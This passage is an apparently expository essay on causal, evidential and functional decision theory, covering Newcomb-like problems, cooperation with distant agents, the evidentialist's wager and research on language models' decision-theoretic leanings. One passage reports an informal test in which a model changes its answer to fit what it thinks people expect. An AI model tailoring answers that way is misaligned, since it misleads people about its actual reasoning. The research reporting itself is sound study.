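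The researchers claim only to show that such an effect is possible. They chose a design that would produce it with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on dilemmas this close to the philosophical one. More realistic training with several agents might push towards CDT less consistently but continue for much longer. The researchers have no good estimate of the overall effect, and they say developers might easily be able to train it away.

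### What a learner finds out about a predictor

Theory had already suggested that learning by trial and error could lead to CDT's choices. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied programs that estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 units. The predictor knows the program's current probability of one-boxing, p, and puts 10 units in the opaque box with that probability. The average rewards are:

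One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Whatever p is, taking both boxes appears to earn 5 more than taking one, so the program learns to take both. As it learns this, p falls to 0 and its average reward falls to 5. It would have averaged 10 by always taking one box.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a program of this kind keeps trying every act and its policy settles, the final policy must be ratifiable. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are the Nash equilibria, so in the copy dilemma such a program can settle only on defection. In some problems the policy never settles. For example, in a version of Death in Damascus where the two cities are equally good, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a program that nearly always picks whichever act currently looks best cannot follow it.

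These results depend on the predictor knowing how often the program one-boxes but not what it will do on a particular occasion. If he could foresee each choice, the program would usually find the opaque box full after one-boxing and empty after two-boxing, and it would learn to one-box. Similarly, Kimi K2.6's 16 responses in training differed because of separate random draws, so a response that cooperated was no more likely than one that defected to face a cooperating copy. If each had faced a duplicate that made the same draws, cooperators would have earned 1 and defectors 0, and training would have rewarded cooperation. Trial and error therefore favors CDT's choice only when the predictor's forecast or the copy's choice does not vary with the learner's choice from one trial to the next.

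The 2021 theorem does not strictly apply to Kimi K2.6, because the researchers used a method that adjusts the probabilities of responses directly instead of estimating the value of each act. The two results still support the same conclusion.

A program can avoid the problem by comparing whole policies instead of acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that cannot describe their environment exactly, so they consider a set of possible environments and pick the policy with the best worst-case result. In a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the program takes only the opaque box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55.

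That is also EDT's threshold for those amounts. Aryal and colleagues argue that their program one-boxes for the right reason, while EDT misrepresents the causal structure of the problem. But they give the program the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the forecast depends on the policy, so it has nothing to learn. The result shows that a program can work out the better policy if it is given a description of how the predictor operates, which is much easier than having to learn how the predictor operates from experience.

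### Skill at decision theory and the rejection of CDT

The 130 questions about attitudes come from DTBench, a benchmark on decisions that involve predictors and near copies. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) explains that DTBench also has 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Oesterheld wrote most of these, and Cooper checked them all. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the 407 correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

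Models that do better on the 407 questions also tend to reject CDT more often on the other 130. The correlation is about 0.8 across models from all developers (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. DTBench seldom distinguishes EDT from FDT, so rejecting CDT does not show which of the two a model favors. Researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct, and both chose FDT every time.

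The questions with correct answers test understanding, such as whether a model can work out what each theory recommends. Someone can understand the theories perfectly while accepting any of them, so high scores on these questions don't show that better reasoners recognise CDT as mistaken. For example, after its training had moved it towards CDT, Kimi K2.6 answered just under 90% of the 407 questions correctly.

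The models probably did not reach their views independently, because they learn from overlapping text, and this makes the correlation weaker evidence against CDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal check in which the leading models all took one box, and suggests that one-boxing may be more common among people who write about decision theory online. Newer models may have absorbed more of that writing, or learned from the output of other models that had. Among Anthropic's flagship models, rejecting CDT correlates as closely with release date as with skill, so anything else that changed between releases could also explain the trend.

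Another possible explanation is that all models have the same bias towards EDT and more capable models apply it more accurately. Researchers tested this by comparing questions about what a theory recommends in a scenario with questions about what the model itself would do. A model's general skill still helped predict its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood the scenario. This result counts against the explanation, but it does not show whether the remaining effect comes from better arguments or different training.

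A model may also give the answer it thinks people expect. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Some of the attitude questions also measure more than decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, discusses a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her learning program will produce an agent that behaves as CDT recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but a model that rejects CDT could also think the assistant has no duty to warn her.

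## Cooperation with distant agents and the evidentialist's wager

Two instances of a language model can learn that they share weights, which can give them a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that an agent can have a similar reason to cooperate with agents she knows nothing about, in parts of the universe that no signal from her can reach. He assumes the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason much as she does but want different things. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

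Suppose a woman cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or use the same resources to build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Far away, a man who cares only about art lives among plenty of art and much suffering, which he could relieve with few resources. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too, and if both help, each does better by their own standards.

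EDT therefore recommends that the woman give some weight to distant agents' values. FDT does too if those agents run the same decision procedure as she does. CDT recommends ignoring those values, because nothing she does affects how the agents choose. The agents she helps need not be the ones who help her, since her choice is evidence about how everyone who reasons as she does will choose.

Oesterheld thinks this kind of reasoning rarely matters on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. We have almost no other evidence about distant agents, and there may be very many of them.

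### When cooperating pays

Oesterheld starts from a version of Hofstadter's game in which each of 20 players can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to her own. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Let N be the number of other agents, g the benefit each cooperator gives her, and c what cooperating costs her. Let δ be the amount by which her cooperating raises the probability that each of the others cooperates. EDT recommends cooperating when:

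N × δ × g > c

With 19 other players, δ must be above 5/38, or about 0.13. With a billion others on the same terms, it only needs to be above 0.0000000025. It does not matter if most agents ignore the argument, because if a billion are correlated with her and δ is 1%, her cooperating is evidence that 10 million more of them cooperate.

But large numbers help this much only if each cooperator benefits everybody. In another calculation, Oesterheld supposes that every agent has different goals and can help k others chosen at random. The size of the population then makes no difference, because a larger population contains more helpers but each is less likely to choose her. He assumes perfect correlation, so cooperating is better when k × g > c. With a weaker correlation, the condition is roughly δ × k × g > c. If each agent can help only one other and δ is 1%, the help must be worth more than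 100 times what the helper gives up. The argument from large numbers therefore works only for goals that many agents share and that any of them can promote anywhere, such as reducing suffering.

If many agents share her goals, however, her cooperating is also evidence that they give something up. Suppose there are two sets of values, and each agent can produce either 1 unit for its own or 3 units for the other. If a fraction s of the distant agents hold the other values, the expected gain for hers is:

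N × δ × (3s − (1 − s)) − 1

With a million agents and a δ of 1%, she gains 9,999 units if s is 0.5 and loses 2,001 if s is 0.2. Once N × δ is large, the better choice depends on whether s is above one quarter. A larger universe increases the gain or loss but does not change which choice is better. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) derives a general condition of this kind, in which an agent weighs what she expects other types of agent to contribute against what she expects her own type to give up.

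### Which agents, and what they want

An evidentialist can trade with distant agents only if they reason as she does but have different values. If her choice were evidence only about near-perfect copies of herself, she would have nobody to trade with, because they would mostly share her values. Oesterheld doubts that the evidence is so limited, because agents with almost any goals can use the same decision theory.

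If Dana cooperates because she accepts the argument for ECL, however, her choice is no evidence about agents who have never considered that argument or who reject it. She also cannot exempt herself and still expect others to cooperate. A man called Dennis might want everyone to follow the rule "cooperate unless your name is Dennis", but if Dana reasons in the same way, she will make an exception for Dana.

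Nobody can reliably measure these correlations. An agent dealing with a near copy might consult a record of how often similar pairs have matched, but no such record exists for distant agents, so any value of δ is a guess.

She must also guess what they want. Agents who care only about their own surroundings gain nothing from her help, so she need consider only values that extend to distant places. Oesterheld suggests inferring these from how biological and cultural evolution shape values. Because there is so little evidence, his practical advice is broad: promote cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and make sure that our better-informed descendants, including any superintelligent AI, reason well about decision theory. He also sees less point in campaigning for one's own contested values, since doing so is evidence that agents with rival values are campaigning for theirs. Many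 people already favor most of this for other reasons, so accepting ECL might change their behavior less than one would expect.

### Dividing the gains

Even agents who are sure they reason alike may not know how to cooperate when their situations differ. Oesterheld imagines three players who own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and have different tastes. Many exchanges would make all three better off, but the players cannot discuss which one to make. He argues that they should all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

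Choosing the weights is difficult because utility has no natural unit. If a player likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, utilities of 4 and 1 describe her tastes correctly, but so do 400 and 100, which would give her a hundred times as much influence on an unweighted sum.

Treutlein treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem between agents who are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. He proves that everyone must maximize the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto efficient outcome. He argues against setting the weights by rescaling utilities to a common variance, since this can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated. He suggests that agents might instead converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains.

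The gains also depend on what each agent believes about the others. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types of agent have equal resources, which each can divide between the two types' goals. The value of spending on a goal is the square root of the amount spent, so the first units do the most good. The table shows the Nash solution for different beliefs. In each case, the beliefs are the same for both types.

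| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Share of resources each agent gives to the other type's goal | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As the probability falls, each agent expects fewer partners and expects each to give less, so the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the probability, or more slowly if value is logarithmic in spending. An agent who takes her own existence as evidence that most others share her values may therefore have little to gain from ECL.

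The Nash solution also requires an assumption about what happens without a compromise, which is hard to specify for agents who never negotiate. Treutlein shows that if the fallback is for each agent to pursue its own values, there is sometimes no stable compromise that makes everyone better off, because some group could always do better by leaving. One reason is that cooperation between two agents can harm a third. If the fallback is instead what each agent would threaten to do, the compromise can leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

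He also proves that any compromise that everyone prefers to acting alone can be an equilibrium for evidential reasoners, given suitable beliefs about how their choices are correlated. So EDT can support cooperation without determining its terms. Agents in contact could bargain over the terms, but distant agents have to guess the same terms independently.

### Ten doses or eleven

Many people doubt EDT too much to act on such an argument. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) that the existence of distant agents gives these people a reason to follow EDT anyway, provided they care about everyone affected.

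Their main example is a Newcomb problem with medicine instead of money. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds either ten doses or none. Each dose saves a life. If the predictor is 99% reliable, EDT's totals are:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1

One-boxing is better by 8.8 lives according to EDT, while two-boxing is better by 1 life according to CDT. Suppose the chooser weights each margin by her credence in the corresponding theory. With 1% credence in EDT, one-boxing gets 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and two-boxing gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she should take both boxes.

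Now suppose that N other people face the same problem and that her one-boxing makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to one-box. EDT's margin becomes 8.8 × (1 + 0.01N). CDT's remains 1, because she has no effect on the others. One-boxing wins at 1% credence once EDT's margin has grown by a factor of 11.25, which takes 1,025 people. The same calculation gives the number needed at other credences:

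| Credence in EDT | Correlated people needed |
|---|---|
| 10.3% | None |
| 5% | 116 |
| 1% | 1,025 |
| 0.1% | About 11,300 |
| 0.0001% | About 11.4 million |

MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers small. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives, and some of those people will approach such problems as the chooser does. They conclude that altruists should typically act as EDT recommends, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be right. The same reasoning applies to someone torn between CDT and FDT, although under FDT only people whose choices come from the same procedure would count. The wager does not work for someone who cares only about her own winnings, because distant people's doses are worth nothing to her.

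### Should anyone hedge between theories?

The calculation treats uncertainty about decision theory much like uncertainty about the weather. MacAskill and colleagues defend this with two cases. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box may hold another million and a stick of gum. The predictor is so reliable that EDT recommends taking one box even in the second case, where doing so gains only the gum. Intuitively, an agent should take one box in the first case and both in the second. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends that combination, but someone who hedges between them would choose it.

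MacAskill had already defended hedging in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016), where he thought it gave new support to the causal approach. The wager leads to a different practical conclusion because it adds the distant agents.

Instead of hedging between decision theories, one could hold that people should follow the theory they think most likely to be correct. Someone unsure whether to hedge needs a further theory to deal with that uncertainty, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They therefore conclude only that if one ought to hedge, one should usually act as EDT recommends.

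Hedging between EDT and CDT also requires a common scale for their stakes. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that the two theories differ only about which probabilities to use, so both should assign the same value to each outcome, such as a life saved.

MacAskill and colleagues answer the possible objection that this choice of scale guarantees victory for EDT by describing a case in which CDT has more at stake. A chooser can take a certain $10,000 for charity along with a box that may hold $20,000 more. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the amounts, always chooses as she does, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. EDT's margin for one-boxing falls from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's margin for two-boxing stays at $10,000, so the scale itself does not favor EDT. They accept that EDT still nearly always has more at stake in practice,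 because they expect people to have very many correlated counterparts.

### Agents who do the opposite

Some distant people may tend to two-box when the chooser one-boxes. If they outnumber those who tend to choose as she does, her one-boxing is evidence that fewer people will be saved. MacAskill and colleagues reply that she should expect agents like herself to be more common unless she has reason to think she is unusual. They add that an exact balance between the two groups would be a striking coincidence. If the opposed agents were more common, EDT would recommend two-boxing, but the stakes would still be higher under EDT than under CDT.

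The point about coincidence does not help someone who has no idea which group is larger. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the people who choose as she does outnumber those who do the opposite by a billion, or are outnumbered by a billion. Her choice then gives no evidence, on average, about how many distant people are saved, and EDT's margin returns to 8.8. The wager therefore requires a positive reason to expect that agents like her are the larger group.

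Oesterheld offers reasons to think that more agents' choices correlate positively with ours than negatively. If we learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, we would raise our estimate of how many others do. Evolution is also unlikely to produce many agents who reason as we do and then reverse the conclusion. And opposition cannot be universal, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. These arguments make it plausible that positive correlations outnumber negative ones, but they don't address agents' values. Agents who choose as we do but have opposite values, like the evil twin, would also reduce the stakes, and it is harder to estimate how common they are.

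### Infinitely many copies

If the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply, it may contain infinitely many exact copies of the chooser. One-boxing is then evidence that infinitely many people each obtain ten doses, while two-boxing is evidence that they each obtain one. In ordinary arithmetic both totals are the same infinity, so EDT seems to give her no reason to prefer either choice.

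MacAskill and colleagues adopt a rule that compares the expected value of two acts within larger and larger regions around the chooser. One act is better if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond some size. By this rule, one-boxing is better, assuming that agents like the chooser predominate in all sufficiently large regions. The advantage EDT assigns to one-boxing grows without limit as the region expands, while the advantage CDT assigns to two-boxing stays at one life. Any credence in EDT above zero is therefore enough to justify one-boxing.

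The rule could recommend two-boxing if those whom the opposed agents save were moved closer to the chooser, even if the same people existed and had the same lives. It seems wrong that location should matter when nobody is better or worse off. MacAskill and colleagues reply that every view about infinite worlds has serious problems, and that the alternative which ignores location makes a great many infinite worlds impossible to compare. They claim only that someone who wants to avoid such widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

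An evidentialist who accepts infinitely many correlated agents also has to change her attitude to risk. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson, 2022) considers a choice between saving one person for certain and taking a 1-in-37 chance of saving 38. A cautious person might prefer the certain rescue. But if infinitely many others choose as she does, the gamble saves an average of about 1.03 people per agent, with practically no risk that the average will be lower. EDT therefore recommends the gamble, however cautious she is. Wilkinson leaves open whether this is an argument for ignoring risk in moral choices or an argument against EDT.

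### The charge of fanaticism

The infinite version of the wager works at any credence in EDT above zero, so it still applies to someone who concludes from this that EDT is probably false. Even if she thinks EDT has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, she must give up a dose that would certainly save a life. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets a tiny probability of an enormous gain outweigh any ordinary good.

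Oesterheld denies that ECL usually has this problem. A small δ applies to each of a vast number of largely independent agents, so if δ is right, some of them will almost certainly respond. Similarly, if each ball in a box of a million has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. This reply works for ECL but not for the wager, because EDT is either right for all agents or wrong for all of them. If it is wrong, the chooser's evidence about distant people gives her no reason to one-box, however many of them there are.

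MacAskill and colleagues introduce hedging as a rule for theories whose credences "aren't very different". This would exempt someone almost certain of CDT, but they drop the restriction in their argument about infinite worlds. A defender of the wager could instead accept fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting it is worse, since doing so can make the ranking of two options depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as events in ancient Egypt.

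A more moderate defender could discount very small probabilities in all decisions, including decisions about which theory to follow. She could then dismiss a one-in-a-trillion credence in EDT and still hedge when her credence is 1%. At 1%, the finite version of the wager needs only about a thousand correlated people, so it does not depend on fanaticism. It still depends on the case for hedging and on the guess about which agents predominate.

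## How the cases compare and who bears the burden of proof

Anyone who hedges between decision theories needs to know roughly how much credence each deserves, and the cases described so far favor different theories. The table shows what each theory recommends when the agent has to choose.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box if the predictor models her procedure |
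| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain, unless she can observe her craving | Smoke |
| Adversarial Offer | Buy a box | Buy nothing | Buy nothing |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| $1 offer from a proposer who predicts | Accept | Accept | Refuse at least some of the time |
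| Mechanical Blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse if the blackmailer rarely errs |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Running program that has worked out FairBot's move | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Two instances of one language model | Defect | Cooperate if a match is likely enough | Cooperate if their shared tendency counts as the output |
| Distant agents with other values | Ignore their values | Give their values some weight | Give them weight if they run the same procedure |

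### What separates the cases

Two facts about a case predict most of these verdicts: whether the outcome the agent cares about depends on a copy or model of her reasoning, and whether she already knows that outcome or what the other party has done.

| | She does not know yet | She already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on a copy or model of her reasoning | CDT disagrees with the others (Newcomb's problem, exact copy, Adversarial Offer) | FDT disagrees with the others (hitchhiker, mugging, $1 offer, Mechanical Blackmail) |
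| Does not depend on one | EDT disagrees with the others (smoking lesion without a noticeable craving, XOR Blackmail) | All three agree (a smoker who knows she has the lesion) |

XOR Blackmail belongs with the smoking lesion, even though its predictor models the recipient, because the prediction doesn't affect whether there are termites. Newcomb's problem also belongs there if the predictor relies only on the player's height and birthplace, since FDT then recommends taking both boxes.

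Each theory is in the minority in one group of cases, so counting rows in the first table wouldn't show which theory is better. Critics could change the count by adding more cases like Adversarial Offer against CDT, or more like the termite letter against EDT.

The cases also differ in whether somebody profits from the agent's theory. Nobody makes money from a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, but the seller in Adversarial Offer profits from followers of CDT, the sender of the termite letter profits from followers of EDT, and the blackmailer with the program profits from both. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this matters in practice, because a causal theorist can dismiss Newcomb's problem as one she will probably never face, but can less easily dismiss a problem that other people can make money by creating.

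FDT agents can be exploited too. The predictor in the counterfactual mugging loses $4,950 on average when he plays against someone who would pay, so he has no financial reason to offer the game. But a swindler could claim that a coin had landed tails and ask for the $100. Let h be the agent's credence, before anyone approaches her, that a person who approaches her with this story will really be running the game. A policy of paying is then worth 4,950h − 100(1 − h), which is positive whenever h is above about 2%, so the swindler needs only a little credibility.

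### Acting for effects as the default

Causalists think the burden of proof falls on anyone who counts something other than an act's effects as a reason for it, because deciding has always been a matter of what to bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not evidence of one. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, concedes that most people expect any general account of how to behave to mention the effects of behavior, whereas EDT gives them no special place.

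Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* defends the causalist position with a simple case. A woman may take either the left or the right of two boxes, which contain the same amount of money. A predictor put $100 in each box if he expected her to go left, and $10 in each if he expected her to go right. She is certain that his prediction is correct. An evidentialist values the left box at $100 and the right box at $10, and so would pay up to $90 to take the left one. A causalist is indifferent between them.

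Gallow thinks the left-hand box is tempting because people confuse control over their beliefs with control over the world. As the woman leans left, she becomes more confident that the boxes hold $100, but leaning doesn't put any money in them. He suggests imagining a friend who can see inside. Whatever the boxes hold, the friend would think that paying extra for one of two identical boxes is a waste of money.

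An evidentialist can answer that someone who pays $80 for the left-hand box leaves with $20, while someone who takes the right-hand box for free leaves with $10. This repeats the argument about riches, and Gallow accepts that not everyone will draw the same lesson from the case as he does.

The appeal to ordinary practice gives CDT little support, because everyday behavior would look much the same whichever theory people followed. People lock their doors and study for exams because of the effects, but these acts are also evidence of good results, so EDT recommends them too. Shafir and Tversky's Newcomb experiment did separate the two theories, and most people took one box. This makes it harder to claim that everyone already reasons as CDT recommends, though it does not show that one-boxing is rational.

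### The value an act would actually have

Andrew Bacon offered a more theoretical argument for CDT in 2022, based on an act's actual value. This is roughly how good things would be if the agent did it, whether or not she knows this. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has an actual value $1,000 higher than one-boxing whether or not the million is there. The agent doesn't know these values, but she can calculate their expected values, which are the same as the values CDT assigns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon shows that only CDT maximizes expected actual value, which he takes to be the basic quantity that should guide action.

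An evidentialist can accept Bacon's result but deny that the quantity it concerns is the one to maximize. Bacon holds the contents of the box fixed when working out how good things "would" be if the chooser took one box, and so excludes the evidence that EDT counts. The evidentialist can say that she also maximizes an expectation, namely of how good the world is given that she does the act. Bacon's argument clarifies what causalists think expected utility is for, but it won't persuade someone who thinks expected utility has a different purpose.

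The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* also distinguishes what an agent should do given her beliefs from what would be best given all the facts. Rescuers who don't know which of two shafts some miners are in should arguably block neither, although blocking the right one would be best. So it can be rational to choose an act that one knows is not the best. But this example doesn't support ignoring the advice of the friend behind the boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the chooser knows what the friend would advise, whereas the rescuers don't know which act is best.

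### What CDT adds to credence and desire

Evidentialists put the burden of proof on causal decision theorists. Ahmed begins the preface to *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) with "Causality is a pointless superstition" and explains that the book will defend only the word "pointless". He takes for granted that there are causes, and asks whether beliefs about them have any special role in decisions.

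Gallow's notation shows what the two sides disagree about:

CDT: U(A) = C · would(A) · D

EDT: V(A) = C(given A) · D

C lists the agent's credences in the different ways the world might be, and D lists how much she wants each to be true. C(given A) lists her credences supposing that she does A. Causal theorists add would(A), which gives what would happen in each of those worlds if she did A. EDT needs only credences and desires, so Ahmed can ask causal theorists for a case in which would(A) is needed and gives the right advice.

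The textbook chapter describes another argument for EDT. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of any statement is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the statement is true. Applying this rule to the statement "I take one box" gives EDT's formula. Causal theorists tend to accept the rule for statements in general, so they have to hold that a rational person sometimes chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one. They can reply that this kind of desirability only measures how welcome a piece of news would be.

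EDT's advantage in simplicity is also smaller than it seems. Isaac Levi objected that people who are still deciding have no credences about what they will do, and EDT needs such credences to calculate its conditional probabilities. James Joyce replied that a person may have credences about her own acts while deliberating, but added that CDT can manage without them. So EDT avoids CDT's need for causal information but requires credences about acts that CDT can do without. Simplicity is a good reason for choosing between theories only if they do equally well in other respects. If EDT gives bad advice about the identical boxes, a causal theorist can blame its omission of causes.

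Causalists long relied on the smoking lesion, but the tickle defence works against its usual version. XOR Blackmail and Gallow's identical boxes are better candidates for meeting Ahmed's challenge because neither involves a craving that the agent could notice. An evidentialist who is willing to pay for the left-hand box can still insist that nobody has met the challenge.

Ahmed also tries to show that the causalists' main complaint about one-boxers applies to causalists themselves. He uses a two-stage case, which Weirich (2015) describes in a review of Ahmed's book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75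 or loses $25.

| Choice and bet | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and a follower of CDT thinks it probably predicted two-boxing. She will take both boxes and bet that the prediction was right, which leaves her with $25 whatever the prediction was. If she had taken one box and bet that the prediction was wrong, she would have had $75 either way. Causal theorists say that a one-boxer is irrational because she knows she could have done better, and Ahmed argues that the same is true of this two-boxer.

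Weirich replies that an agent directly controls each choice but not the whole sequence, so a principle about single choices need not apply to sequences. The reply is consistent, but the agent still misses a certain $50. EDT does no better if the principle is extended to sequences. It recommends taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, which is worth $105 on average, but taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong would pay $50 more in each column. Ahmed can accept this because he rejects the principle. The case therefore threatens one argument for two-boxing without supporting one-boxing.

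### What an agent can influence

CDT's extra item has to specify what would happen if the agent acted differently. That is difficult if determinism is true, because the past and the laws of nature together would fix everything she does, and a different act would require a different past or a violation of the laws.

Ahmed uses this in a case called Betting on the Past. Alice is highly confident that determinism is true and that she is still free to choose between two bets. Both bets concern P, the statement that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet.

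| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Second bet | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Taking the second bet is evidence that P is true and that Alice wins $1. Taking the first is evidence that P is false and that she loses $1. EDT therefore recommends the second bet. CDT recommends the first, because she cannot influence the past and the first bet pays $9 more whether or not P is true.

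Weirich compares this to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who never errs. If Alice takes the first bet and loses $1, a causal theorist can say that she would have lost $10 by taking the second. But Alice's case is harder for CDT. We can describe a world in which an excellent predictor makes a mistake, but nobody could win the $10 from the first bet. It pays only if the past causes Alice to take the second bet, and in that case she does not take the first.

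Several philosophers have proposed amendments to CDT in response, and others defend it as it stands. An amendment might let Alice suppose that the past would have been different if she had chosen differently. Anyone who proposes this would have to explain why a chooser in Newcomb's problem isn't also allowed to suppose that the forecast would have been different.

Ahmed concludes more broadly from such cases that causal theorists imagine a part of the agent that can affect the world without being affected by it. He thinks decisions are as open to outside influence as digestion is. Some causal theorists accept part of this description. In Christopher Hitchcock's version of CDT, for example, the agent pretends that nothing causes her act.

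Foreknowledge raises a similar difficulty. Gallow defines it as knowledge of a future event that is caused by the event itself, as knowledge from a time traveler might be. In his example, Santa has left one gift for a girl and one for her sister, and one gift contains a toy while the other contains a lump of coal. The girl can put a decorative sticker on either gift, and an oracle who sees the future tells her that the gift she puts it on contains the toy. EDT recommends putting the sticker on her own gift. CDT is indifferent, because the sticker has no effect on which gift contains the toy.

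The usual instruction to hold the causal past fixed does not work here, because the girl's causal past includes both the oracle's report and her own choice, which helped cause the report. Gallow proposes that she imagine making a choice that does not depend on anything earlier, and then work out what else would change. Under that supposition, the toy stays where Santa put it. He concludes that foreknowledge poses no new problem for a suitable version of CDT, though he does not claim this for some versions, including Lewis's.

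Gallow's answer seems right about the sticker, but these cases weaken the claim that CDT merely describes how people already reason. Everyone has a rough idea of what they can influence, but that idea does not determine what to hold fixed when the past contains a report of one's own choice, and causal theorists disagree about this. FDT has a similar problem because it requires supposing that a procedure gives a different output. EDT avoids both problems because it depends only on what the agent's act is evidence for.

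### Judging theories by what they earn

If neither side can claim the default, one could compare the theories by their results. Preston Greene's "success-first" approach is to look for the theories that would best bring about what is ultimately valuable under certain idealized conditions. *Newcomb's Problem*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that applying Greene's test to dispositions leads to a theory that recommends taking only one box even when both are transparent.

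Even if we leave out problems that pay people for following a particular theory, which theory's followers earn more depends on how often they face each of the other problems. With a predictor who models choosers and is right 90% of the time, followers of EDT earn an average of $799,000 more than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem. In XOR Blackmail, with a 10% chance of termites, they lose an average of $900 more. Followers of EDT would therefore earn more overall unless people faced XOR Blackmail at least 888 times as often as Newcomb's problem.

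FDT does well in both problems, which counts in its favor. But philosophers invented most of these cases to make a rival theory look bad, and XOR Blackmail comes from two defenders of FDT. Success on these cases is therefore weaker evidence than success on problems drawn from real life.

Sjölander makes a more basic complaint, that people claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He criticizes both sides, quoting Joyce, who is convinced that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, and Levinstein and Soares, who say that EDT gets it right. Sjölander measures a theory's performance by the average utility people would get if a policymaker could make everyone follow it, for example through education.

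In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which the predictor becomes more likely to expect two-boxing if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. Switching everyone from EDT to CDT gains each person x from the transparent box and costs them zΔ on average from the opaque one. CDT therefore does better when:

Δ < x / z

With the usual sums, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. Which theory earns more depends on whether the forecast responds to people's decision theory, and a predictor can be accurate even if it doesn't. Neal's statistical predictor could be right 77% of the time and still make the same forecasts after everyone switched decision theories, if his rule stayed the same. Then Δ is 0 and CDT earns $1,000 more. A predictor who watches eye movements or brain activity might notice the switch. If Δ were 0.5, EDT would earn $499,000 more.

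Stating the measure used to compare the theories also reveals ambiguities in them. Sjölander defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect in a population. Suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and worse for 40%, and everyone gets a utility of 1 from the act that is better for them and 0 from the other. If everyone follows CDT in this sense, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone correctly judges which act is better for them and does it, the average is 1. Sjölander calls the second approach "personal decision theory" and suspects that some philosophers had it in mind when they wrote about CDT.

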